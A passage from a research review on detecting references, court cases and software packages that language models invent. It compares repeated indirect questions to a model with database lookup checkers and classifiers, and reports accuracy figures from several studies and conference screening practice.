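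Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons in the model whose activity predicted errors in each field. They identified 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs, out of nearly 1.8 million. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent, whereas switching off random neurons lowered it to 15.3 per cent. Making the title neurons four times as active cut title accuracy from 76.3 to 4.7 per cent.

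This is good evidence that some of these neurons contribute to errors, but weaker evidence that each set affects only one field. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2 per cent, almost as much as switching off the author neurons, and slightly lowered year accuracy. Each test also requested only 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points amounts to about six references.

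### Questions about content

Agrawal and colleagues also suggested asking for "notable, distinguishing details" about whatever the model might have invented. For a paper, these could be its method or main findings. Two correct descriptions rarely use the same words, so someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing.

*Priced Guidance* (2026) used a language model as the judge. The experimenters gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 AI papers and asked for each paper's research problem, method and findings. They removed everything after a colon, because subtitles often reveal the content. The judge then compared each answer with a summary of the real paper and scored the match from 0 to 100.

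Scores were high for papers published up to November 2025 and fell sharply for later ones, presumably because the model had not seen them in training. The drop suggests that the model could not score highly just by guessing from the title. But the papers came from a list of daily selections, so they were probably better known than most. The test also compared the model's answers with the real paper, not with each other.

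A model's guesses about an invented paper could still agree, because it bases them all on the same title. It will probably describe "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" as a survey of communication complexity in every session. The question would need to be about something the title doesn't reveal.

Comparing exact words would be too strict. *PaperScorer* (2026) asked a model to continue from a paper's title with its abstract, then measured how many words the output shared, in order, with the real abstract. The average score was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even abstracts on unrelated subjects would normally score higher because they share common words, so the model may have written hardly any abstract text.

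Narrower questions are easier to score but may not meet the other conditions. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tests a model's memory of the direction of a study's effect, the test statistic and the sample size. If the direction can only be positive, negative or null, two guesses will match each other at least a third of the time. Two guesses at an exact sample size would rarely match, but a model is also much less likely to remember it.

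### Combining several details

Asking about several details could save real works whose authors the model doesn't know. Suppose the model gives the same authors in all three sessions for 30 per cent of real works and the same year for 60 per cent. For invented works, take the earlier figures of 0.25 per cent for authors and 4 per cent for years. If the two details are independent, the possible rules give these results:

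| A title passes if all three sessions agree on | Real works that pass | Invented works that pass |
|---|---|---|
| the authors | 30% | 0.25% |
| the year | 60% | 4% |
| either the authors or the year | 72% | 4.2% |
| both the authors and the year | 18% | 0.01% |

Accepting a reference when either detail matches keeps many real works that would otherwise be rejected, but it also lets through more invented titles, nearly all because their years match by chance. Requiring both details to match rejects almost every invented title, but also most real ones.

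The details are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that can give a famous paper's authors can often give its year too, and an invented title that suggests a particular book may lead the model to give both that book's authors and its date. If so, accepting either detail would save fewer real works than the table shows, and requiring both would let more invented works through.

Tools that check citations against databases already combine fields. *Hallucination Detector* scores how closely a citation matches a real record, with each field rated from 0 to 100:

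score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

The year does not count toward the score. A citation with a perfect title but entirely wrong authors and journal scores 60, enough for a "partial" match but below the 80 needed for "verified". Of 100 known false citations, the tool labelled six as verified. The test included no real citations, so it can't show how often the tool would wrongly flag one.

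*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fails a citation if any field clearly conflicts with the record, though it allows some differences in venue and year between preprints and published versions. Such a strict rule would work badly for details recalled by a model. If each of five details independently had a 90 per cent chance of being stable for a real paper, only 59 per cent of real papers would pass.

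Rao and Callison-Burch argue that checking the authors, venue and year is enough to catch an entry that describes the wrong paper. They classed only 14 of their 1,372 faulty entries as clear cases of this, so the evidence is thin. In the one they print, GPT-5 had described a different paper with the same first author and year but a different journal.

No one appears to have tested whether combining agreement on several remembered details detects invented references better than using agreement on authors alone. Agrawal and colleagues left this for future work, and the database tools don't rely on a model's memory. A fair test would need to choose the weight given to each detail on one set of titles and measure the results on another, because the weights might suit only the titles used to choose them.

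Asking for all the details in one question would take little more computation than asking for the authors alone. But the details the model wrote first could influence the later ones, so if it began with the wrong authors, it might then give a year and venue that fit them.

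## Whether the method works for people, court cases and software packages

Agrawal and colleagues tested the indirect question only on titles of papers and books in computer science. A title rarely changes, the work has authors to ask about, it probably appears many times in the training data, and anyone can check whether it exists. Other things that language models invent lack at least one of these advantages.

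| | Fixed name | Creator to ask about | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and books | Usually | Authors | Web search, library catalogues |
| People | No, many share a name | None | Mostly for public figures |
| US federal court cases | Yes, with the citation | The judge who wrote the opinion | Published court reports |
| Software packages | Partly, since some have two names | Maintainers, who can change | Registries that anyone can add to |
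| Events | Often several names | None | Mostly for large events |

### Facts that appear once and facts that appear often

The method needs a model that has learned some details about real things, so it matters how often those details are repeated in the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala work out which kinds of fact a model should get wrong even if its training text contains no errors. One example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. What she ate can't be predicted from a rule, and probably nobody else wrote about it.

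Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training text appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule from 1953, then predicts that about half of future lunch reports won't be in the text. A model that imitates the text closely will therefore produce a new lunch report about half the time. It can't distinguish true new reports from false ones, and far more possible reports are false than true, so almost all of its new reports will be wrong.

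Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

hallucination rate ≥ *S* − *m* − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *S* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *m* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and *F*/*H* is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones. If *S* is 50 per cent, *m* is 0, there are a million documents, and each true fact has a billion false alternatives, then the model must be wrong at least 49.3 per cent of the time.

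The theorem assumes, among other things, that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026), which restates the theorem, points out that without this assumption the error term grows with the size of the training set until the bound is uninformative.

People want others to know about their publications, unlike their lunches. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, their institution's website and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few references to appear only once, apart from very recent ones, and see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have far more parameters than there are papers, but it must also store much besides titles.

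They did not count how often references appear in any real training set, so this is an expectation, not a measurement. The theorem also concerns how often models make errors, not whether anyone can detect them. Still, it suggests that the indirect question should fail for a real person or event that appears only once in the training text, because the model will probably have to guess the details, and its answers may vary as much as they would for an invented one.

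### People

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model check its own statements about people by answering open questions. In their main example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, then writes a question to check each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?". It answers the questions in separate prompts that don't contain the draft. The answers are Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, so the final list leaves both out.

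The researchers tried this on 56 questions asking for people in a given profession who were born in a given city, and took the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database. They used Llama 65B, which Meta released in 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest now. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct.

| How the model answered the checking questions | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
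|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| In the same prompt as the draft | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Together, in a prompt without the draft | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Each in its own prompt | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The best version cut the number of wrong names by 77 per cent, but it also cut the number of right ones by 36 per cent. Leaving the draft out of the prompt clearly helped, probably for the same reason that the indirect question needs separate sessions. Giving each question its own prompt did not improve the results further on these lists.

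Checking helped because the model did much better on single questions than on lists. About 17 per cent of the names in its lists were right, compared with about 70 per cent of its answers to individual checking questions.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions with yes-or-no questions. When each question had its own prompt, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes-or-no questions 0.19. When the prompt also contained the draft, both gave 0.15. The results slightly favour open questions, but the test had only 55 items. These came from Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films and orchids of Vietnam, so the test wasn't about people in particular.

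One of their examples shows how a yes-or-no question can produce a wrong answer. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but it answered yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957.

In a further test, in which the model wrote biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could support rose from 55.9 to 71.4 per cent, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, still did better on very rare facts.

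All of this concerns claims about real people, such as Clinton and Bloomberg, and the draft was wrong only about where they were born. Unlike with the indirect question, the model answers each checking question only once, at temperature 0, and then compares the answer with the draft. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated answers would agree less often for people who don't exist.

Someone could still try the indirect question on a suspicious name, for example by asking in several sessions where a supposed expert studied. It would probably work less well than for papers. Many real people share a name, so different sessions might describe different people, and most people appear rarely in the training data, if at all. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which shows how a real person can look invented. The method would also be hard to test fairly, because failing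 to find someone online doesn't prove that the person was made up.

### Court cases

Court cases are closer to papers, because a published US case has a name, a citation that gives the volume and page, and usually a judge who signed the opinion. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models about 5,000 real cases from each of three levels of the federal courts. One of the researchers, Mirac Suzgun, also worked on the reference experiment.

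They asked directly whether each case was real, then repeated the question with fake cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262". The table shows how often each model answered that a case was real. The last column is the AUC for district court cases.

| Model | Supreme Court, real | Supreme Court, fake | District courts, real | District courts, fake | AUC, district courts |
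|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0% | 83% | 7% | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | over 99% | 66% | over 99% | 97% | 0.52 |
| PaLM 2 | 95% | 17% | 98% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70% | 0% | 76% | 0% | 0.88 |

The pattern resembles the one for references, where the plain direct question worked well on GPT-4 but was hardly better than guessing on ChatGPT. In the table, GPT-4 and Llama 2 both accepted most of the real cases, which doesn't support Dahl and colleagues' conclusion that both models are simply biased toward denying that a case exists. Llama 2 did show that bias when the researchers added three worked examples to the question, and it then denied the existence of every real case.

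The researchers supplied the fake cases. A model's own inventions may look more plausible to it and be harder to detect, so these AUCs may overstate how well the method would work on a chatbot's citations.

The researchers also asked the models who wrote each case's majority opinion, which is almost exactly the indirect question. GPT-4 was wrong for 80 per cent of Supreme Court cases, 95 per cent of appeals cases and 92 per cent of district court cases. The other models did about as badly or worse. But these error rates don't show how well the indirect question would work, because the method depends on whether a model's answers agree with each other.

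Their calibration figures give a rough idea of how often a model's answers match its top choice. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and compared the share that matched with how often the top choice was right. The models were consistently overconfident, so adding the reported gap to the accuracy gives the approximate rate of matching answers. For GPT-4, that rate is about 64 per cent for Supreme Court cases and 40 per cent for appeals cases.

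GPT-4 therefore often repeated the wrong judge. One reason may be that the question gave the year and the citation, which narrow the choice considerably. The Supreme Court has only nine justices at a time, so two answers would match one time in nine if a model guessed evenly among them. But Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean.

If asked who wrote the opinion in an invented appeals case with a realistic citation, GPT-4 would probably also name a plausible judge, and might well give the same name when asked again. The invented case would then be hard to tell from the 95 per cent of real ones whose author GPT-4 failed to identify. This is an inference, because the researchers did not ask who wrote the opinions in the fake cases. Their real cases were also a random sample, whereas a chatbot is more likely to cite famous ones. For Supreme Court cases,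 the error rates of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were sharply lower among the most prominent tenth.

For questions without an answer key, such as what a case decided, Dahl and colleagues used disagreement itself as evidence. They asked each question twice at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so

error rate ≥ share of questions with contradictory answers.

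This is only a lower bound, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. GPT-4 contradicted itself only 8 per cent of the time when asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, mostly because it tended to reply that the litigation ended there. In fact, many such cases go back to a lower court. The researchers knew of the reference experiment but were unwilling to assume that consistent answers are more likely to be right.

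Contradictions were common on the other questions. The table gives GPT-4's rates for 100 cases at each level.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts behind the case | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| Central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% |

These cases were all real. A user who treated a contradiction about the holding as a sign that the case was invented would have rejected most of them. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that disagreement can mean the model is wrong about a real thing just as easily as it can mean the thing is invented.

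### Software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) studied 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. They then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. According to Help Net Security's *Package hallucination*, 43 per cent of the invented names came back in all ten runs, 58 per cent came back more than once, and 39 per cent never came back.

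Naser found that references appearing in at least two of three runs were usually real. A user who applied the same rule to software packages would accept many invented names, because an invented name can recur in ten runs out of ten, just as a real one can. The prompt may cause this repetition, since a request for code that does a particular job can suggest an obvious package name.

Spracklen and colleagues also asked four of the models whether package names were valid, and three were right more than 75 per cent of the time. A model can therefore produce the same invented name repeatedly and still often reject it when asked. However, Raj and Sahu (2026) warn in *Names Can Hurt* that a model checking its own suggestions can make the same errors that produced them.

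When Llama 3.1 8B kept suggesting suspicious packages in their experiment, they passed the prompt to a second model from the same family, Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The two models didn't necessarily suggest the same names. About a third of the prompts in the full set were deliberate traps, so the failure rate would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

Models from different companies can also invent the same package names. Churilov (2026) ran the earlier study's prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 for a replication, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. In its November 2026 revision, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of each model's package mentions were invented, and all five models had 104 invented names in common.

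Those 104 names are under 5 per cent of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42 per cent of all the invented mentions. Agreement between models is therefore least useful for the most frequent inventions. In the 2024 models, by contrast, 81 per cent of the invented names came from a single model.

Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may use an informal name for a package, and that name then ends up in every company's training data, or models may apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Just over half of the 104 names are one character away from the name of a registered package.

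An earlier version of the study reported 127 shared names, 26 of which turned out to be correct when the study was revised. Some Python packages have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, "opencv-python" is called "cv2" in code. Paper titles rarely cause this problem.

An invented package name can also become a real package, and then a registry search no longer shows that a model made it up. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting "huggingface-cli", which didn't exist, and published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Such registrations seem to be rare. About 1 per cent of the names in Churilov's study appeared in a registry within six months.

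None of these studies tests the indirect question. They measure whether a model repeats a name, whereas with the indirect question the model is given the name and has to supply another detail, such as a package's maintainer. A model might suggest the same invented package in all ten of ten runs but name a different maintainer each time. The indirect question would then catch an invention that a check for repeated names would miss.

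Nobody appears to have tried detecting invented software packages by asking a model who maintains them, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work well. Tutorials cover how to install a package much more often than they identify its maintainers, so models may not know who maintains real packages either. An invented name that closely resembles a registered package's name could also lead the model to give that package's maintainers, much as a slightly wrong title leads it to give a real book's authors.

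### Events and objects with no single creator

Earthquakes and battles have no authors, so asking who wrote them cannot show whether they are invented. Agrawal and colleagues suggest asking instead for "notable, distinguishing details" about the item in separate sessions, and having a language model judge whether the answers are consistent. They proposed this as future work, extending their comparison with police interviews, and did not test it.

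As with references, the method works only if the model's guesses about an invented item rarely match, but the name of an event can make them match. Suppose a model invents a bridge collapse and names it after a town and a year. It can then repeat the place, the year and the kind of accident in every session from the name alone. The user would have to ask for something the name doesn't reveal, such as which company built the bridge.

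Real events often have several published figures, so a model could give different answers about a real event, each supported by a source. Early news reports of a disaster may give one death toll and the official inquiry another, and historians may disagree about when a war began. Numbers may therefore be a less useful test than they seem, even though guesses seldom match exactly.

The closest evidence comes from the legal study. Much as the proposal suggests, Dahl and colleagues used a language model to compare answers about distinguishing details, in this case a case's facts and central holding. On 100 of those comparisons, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4's judgements about as well as they agreed with each other, so the comparison step seems to work. But GPT-4 often contradicted itself about real cases, even though cases are better documented than most local events.

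It would also be hard to measure how well the proposal works. Agrawal and colleagues point out that, for things other than references, it may be impossible to tell whether a model made something up if testers can't access its training data, and unclear even if they can. Testers could avoid this problem by making up events themselves, as Dahl and colleagues did with court cases. They would then know which events were false, but not whether a model's own inventions are as easy to detect as theirs.

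## Questioning the model compared with searching a database

Agrawal and colleagues conceded that searching a curated index would catch more invented references than questioning the model did. Tests from 2026 support this, but the lookup tools also flagged many real references, so people still have to check the results.

### How a lookup checker works

A lookup checker compares each entry in a reference list with outside records. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe one called CiteTracer, which works in four steps:

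1. **Parsing.** It splits each entry in a PDF or BibTeX file into fields such as title, authors, venue, year and DOI.
2. **Searching.** It looks through citations it has already verified, then follows any link or DOI in the entry, then queries eight bibliographic sources, and finally searches the web. It stops once it has enough evidence that the citation is real.
3. **Comparing.** Fixed rules compare each field with the records and ignore differences in capitals, punctuation and common abbreviations. A language model handles the differences that the rules can't settle.
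4. **Verdict.** It labels the citation real, hallucinated or "potential". The last label covers cases such as a blog post that no index lists, or an author cited as "Kate" whose paper has "Katherine".

CiteTracer counts a real paper with the wrong year as hallucinated, so its label covers much more than invented references. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own tool, RefChecker, on conference papers and used a narrower definition, counting only works that don't exist and author lists that differ substantially from the record.

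The comparison step catches hybrid references. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a citation to ATOM3D, a real 13-author paper on molecules. The citation has the right title, but seven of the ten people it names did not write the paper. A checker that searched only for the title would accept it.

### How often lookup checkers are wrong

Badalova and Mayr tried five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not trace.

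| Checker | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that caught nearly all the problem references also flagged about half of the correct ones. With each verdict treated as a yes or no, the checkers' AUCs range from 0.49 for HalRef to 0.74 for Hallucinator, well below the 0.877 for the indirect question on GPT-4. This doesn't mean that asking GPT-4 works better than looking references up, since the checkers had to find wrong details as well as invented works, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

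Many false alarms come from parsing errors. An audit of AI survey papers, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), checked 5,514 citations against two indexes and failed to verify 939. It attributed 78.5 per cent of the failures to garbled text, 16.4 per cent to broken DOI links and only 5.1 per cent to works with no close match. The last figure is probably too low, because the audit classed a failure as garbled text whenever the citation was at least 25 per cent similar to some record, and many invented titles are that similar to a real one.

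Li and colleagues' results show the effect of parsing more directly. CiteTracer wrongly labelled 3.3 per cent of real citations as hallucinated when it read them from BibTeX files, where the fields are already separate, and 6.8 per cent when it read them from PDFs. Hallucinator's rate rose from 3 to 17 per cent, and the PDF results covered only 579 of the 1,015 real citations.

Gaps in the indexes cause other errors, so most checkers also search the web. When Tong and colleagues turned off the search engines in their own checker, CiteAnchor, its F1 score fell from 0.841 to 0.734. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of false citations caught with the share of flags that are right.) Turning off the bibliographic databases instead lowered the score to 0.773.

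Results also vary with the language model that makes the final judgement. Of 467 false citations from real manuscripts, the CiteAudit checker built by Shi and colleagues caught 444 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When Tong and colleagues reran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it caught 361.

The choice of test matters even more. Shi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to judge citations. In a test where they had made the false entries by altering real references, it wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real ones. On references from actual manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889. A good score on clean, artificial data is therefore weak evidence that a checker will work on a submitted paper.

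### Asking and looking up on the same references

No one appears to have tested the indirect question and a lookup checker on the same references. The closest comparison is by Tong and colleagues, who used Shi and colleagues' manuscript citations and GPT-5.6 Luna in every condition. In one condition, the model judged each citation without looking anything up, which is much like asking it the direct question.

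| Method | False citations caught, out of 467 | Real citations wrongly flagged, out of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 120 | 54 |
| CiteAudit | 361 | 120 |
| CiteAnchor | 378 | 54 |

CiteAnchor caught three times as many false citations as the model alone, with the same number of false alarms. Its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for the model alone.

The test was hard for a model working from memory. Tong and colleagues traced 423 of the false citations and found that 252 referred to a real work but got some detail wrong, usually the authors. A model that recognised the title could easily accept such a citation. Asking the model who wrote the work and comparing its answer with the citation might have caught more of these errors, but only for papers whose authors the model had learned.

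A lookup also gives a reviewer something to inspect. For citations to real works, CiteAnchor both flagged the error and proposed a source 65.9 per cent of the time, and 95.2 per cent of those proposals were right. An editor can open the proposed paper and compare its authors with those in the citation. The indirect question produces only lists of names, so an author accused of inventing a reference could reasonably reply that the model was wrong.

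Cost gives little reason to prefer either method. Russinovich and colleagues report that one large scan with RefChecker cost about 4 cents per paper. CiteAnchor cost roughly $12 for all 3,356 citations, or 0.4 cents per citation, and CiteAudit with the same model cost about 1.1 cents per citation. At the prices Shi and colleagues list for GPT-5.2, the tokens used by the original indirect question would cost between 0.1 and 0.8 cents per title. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

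The indirect question probably won't help with works missing from the indexes, because few people discuss such works online in many cases, so a model is unlikely to name their authors correctly. The exceptions are well-known works outside the academic record, such as a popular manual or an influential blog post. A model may name the author of one of these when a bibliographic index has no entry, though an ordinary web search would usually find the work too.

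The indirect question has a clearer advantage where outside searches are impossible or forbidden. Conferences must keep submissions confidential, and Tong and colleagues point out that even a checker with a locally hosted model sends its search queries to outside services. A model on the editor's computer can answer questions about authors without sending anything out. But lookup can also work offline. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three computer science indexes, although it missed the most problem references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

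### How conferences use the checkers

The machine learning conference ICLR used automated lookup in 2026, when it received 19,525 valid submissions. According to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026), software extracted the references and checked them against several databases and a web search. The software produced many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, therefore reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again.

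At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let the authors appeal.

The human checks were necessary because CiteAnchor wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of real citations. If errors are independent, a paper with 50 real references has roughly a 61 per cent chance of at least one false flag, which at ICLR's scale would mean nearly 12,000 papers. The indirect question would do far worse, since a threshold of 0.5 rejected 30 per cent of GPT-4's grounded titles. At that rate, a list of 50 real references would get 15 false flags.

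Li and colleagues later ran CiteTracer on 807 fabricated citations from 647 submissions that ICLR had rejected. It labelled 796 of them hallucinated and the other 11 potential. This is a good result, but the set contains no real citations, so it can't show how many false alarms the tool would raise. The chairs had also found these citations with a lookup system, so the set would not include any that such systems tend to miss.

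Less is public about NeurIPS 2026. Under the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors are responsible for their references, and hallucinated citations violate the code of conduct. Tong and colleagues write that the conference also ran automated checks and passed flagged references to human reviewers, but they cite only a Reddit thread for this. ACL also used software and human experts to check the references in the final versions of its accepted papers.

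### A classifier that reads only the citation

A third option is to judge a citation from its text alone, without a database or a model's memory of the work. Naser trained a classifier on the text of 69,557 citations from ten models. It uses 27 simple features, such as title length, the number of authors, the year, and whether the entry contains "et al.". In his data, 22 per cent of verified citations had "et al.", compared with 5 per cent of those he classed as hallucinated.

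The best single feature, how recent the year is, has an AUC of only 0.619. The best classifier combines the features using a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and has an AUC of 0.876.

Naser then trained on nine of the ten models and tested on the tenth, leaving out each model in turn. The average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. A user with a new model can't know in advance where in this range its AUC will fall.

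The first figure is almost the same as the indirect question's AUC on GPT-4, but the labels are very different. Naser estimates that 58.3 per cent of the citations he classed as hallucinated were probably real works that narrowly missed his matching threshold, so the classifier may have learned to spot sloppy entries as much as invented works. Several models also cite the same famous papers, so a model left out of training could still cite works from the classifier's training data.

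The classifier's features depend heavily on citation format. If a reference manager shortened every long author list to "et al.", an invented entry would look more like a real one. Naser also tested only citations that models had written, so the classifier might do worse on a bibliography that people compiled.

He suggests using the classifier before a lookup, and estimates that it could cut the number of lookups by 40 to 60 per cent. This is sensible because the classifier costs almost nothing to run. It would be a poor way to decide whether a reference is invented, since a short author list is no evidence that a particular paper doesn't exist.

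### When the model can search the web

Agreement between sessions measures what a model remembers only if the model must answer from memory. With web search, it can copy the authors' names from a page it finds. Suppose each session has a 90 per cent chance of finding the same page and copying its names. Even if the model learned nothing about the paper in training, all three answers will then match at least 73 per cent of the time, as often as for the well-remembered work in the earlier calculation.

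Letting the model search the web helps with obscure real papers, which would otherwise fail the test, but it doesn't reliably help with invented ones. If nothing on the web matches an invented title, the model may report that it found nothing, or it may find the closest real paper and give that paper's authors every time.

Web pages that repeat an invented reference, like the one Tay traced, can also mislead a model. Tong and colleagues describe a citation that credits "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models" to Chen Zhu and others, with an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. The title appears in no bibliographic record, but web pages repeat the citation. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it both with and without web search. CiteAudit also accepted it, pointing to a page that reproduced the title and authors. CiteAnchor rejected it because the arXiv number led to another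 paper and because it does not count a page that merely repeats a citation as a record of the work.

When search is turned on, it makes more sense to ask the model for the publisher's page and open it than to ask three times who wrote the paper.

A user also cannot assume that a model has searched just because it could. Shi and colleagues found that models did not reliably search even when told to. Rao and colleagues examined the links that ten models and research agents, all with web access, gave in their answers. They called a link hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 per cent of the links were hallucinated.

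For four of OpenAI's models, every link that failed to load was missing from the archive. Real search results should include some pages that have since gone offline, so these models had probably made up the addresses. If a model with search can still make up a link, it can also answer a question about authors from memory, and the user may not know whether it searched. Turning search off in the settings is safer than telling the model not to use it.

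Rao and colleagues also built a lookup tool, urlhealth, that models can use while they write. It tests whether a link loads and, if the page is missing, whether the archive has a copy. They gave it to three models answering 435 questions and let the models correct their own links. The share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

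The tool worked less well with GPT-5-nano, a smaller model that kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. The tool also could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of the links in the three larger models' final answers, often because a site blocked automated requests. A link can load even when the citation's title or authors are wrong.

### When the model declines to answer

A model without search may refuse to name any authors. The original scoring counts a refusal as disagreement, but it is harder to interpret than conflicting author lists. It may mean that the model doesn't recognise the title, or only that its developer trained it to be cautious about citations.

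Suppose a model declines to answer in all three sessions for 80 per cent of invented titles and 40 per cent of real ones. Three refusals then double the odds that a title is invented. In a bibliography where 5 per cent of the references are invented, this raises the probability that the title is invented to only about 10 per cent, which is reason to look it up but not to reject it.

Refusals also limit the method, which relies on models guessing when they don't recognize a work, because only guesses produce conflicting lists. If a model refused exactly when it didn't recognize a work, one question would reveal as much as three. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in the biomedical study were far less reliable than that. Telling the model to give its best guess might bring back the conflicting lists, but no one seems to have tested this.

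### Where indirect questions are still useful

The model could still be used to screen references before a database lookup. If 50 of 1,000 references were invented and scores followed the pattern in the published GPT-4 sample, about 107 titles would score 0, including 43 of the 50 invented ones. Looking up only those titles would avoid almost nine tenths of the lookups but miss seven invented references. The saving would probably be smaller for a real bibliography, where the model would recognise fewer of the works.

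An automated lookup now costs about as much as questioning the model, so screening is worthwhile mainly when a person has to do the searching, for instance in library catalogues that software can't query. Naser's classifier might screen references more cheaply than the questions do, but no one has compared the two methods.

Another use is checking references without access to outside records, such as on an isolated computer or for a confidential manuscript. The model then has to run locally, and the smaller open models in the original experiment did poorly. Newer ones may do better, but they need testing before anyone relies on them.

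Indirect questions are most useful in research on what models remember. A database can show whether a paper exists, but not whether a model has learned who wrote it. Researchers could also use the questions to find out whether invented references are entering the training data. With search turned off, they could repeatedly ask successive models who wrote a paper named in a widely copied false citation. If older models gave inconsistent names and a newer one always gave the names in the citation, the newer model probably learned the citation, provided the title alone did not suggest those names.
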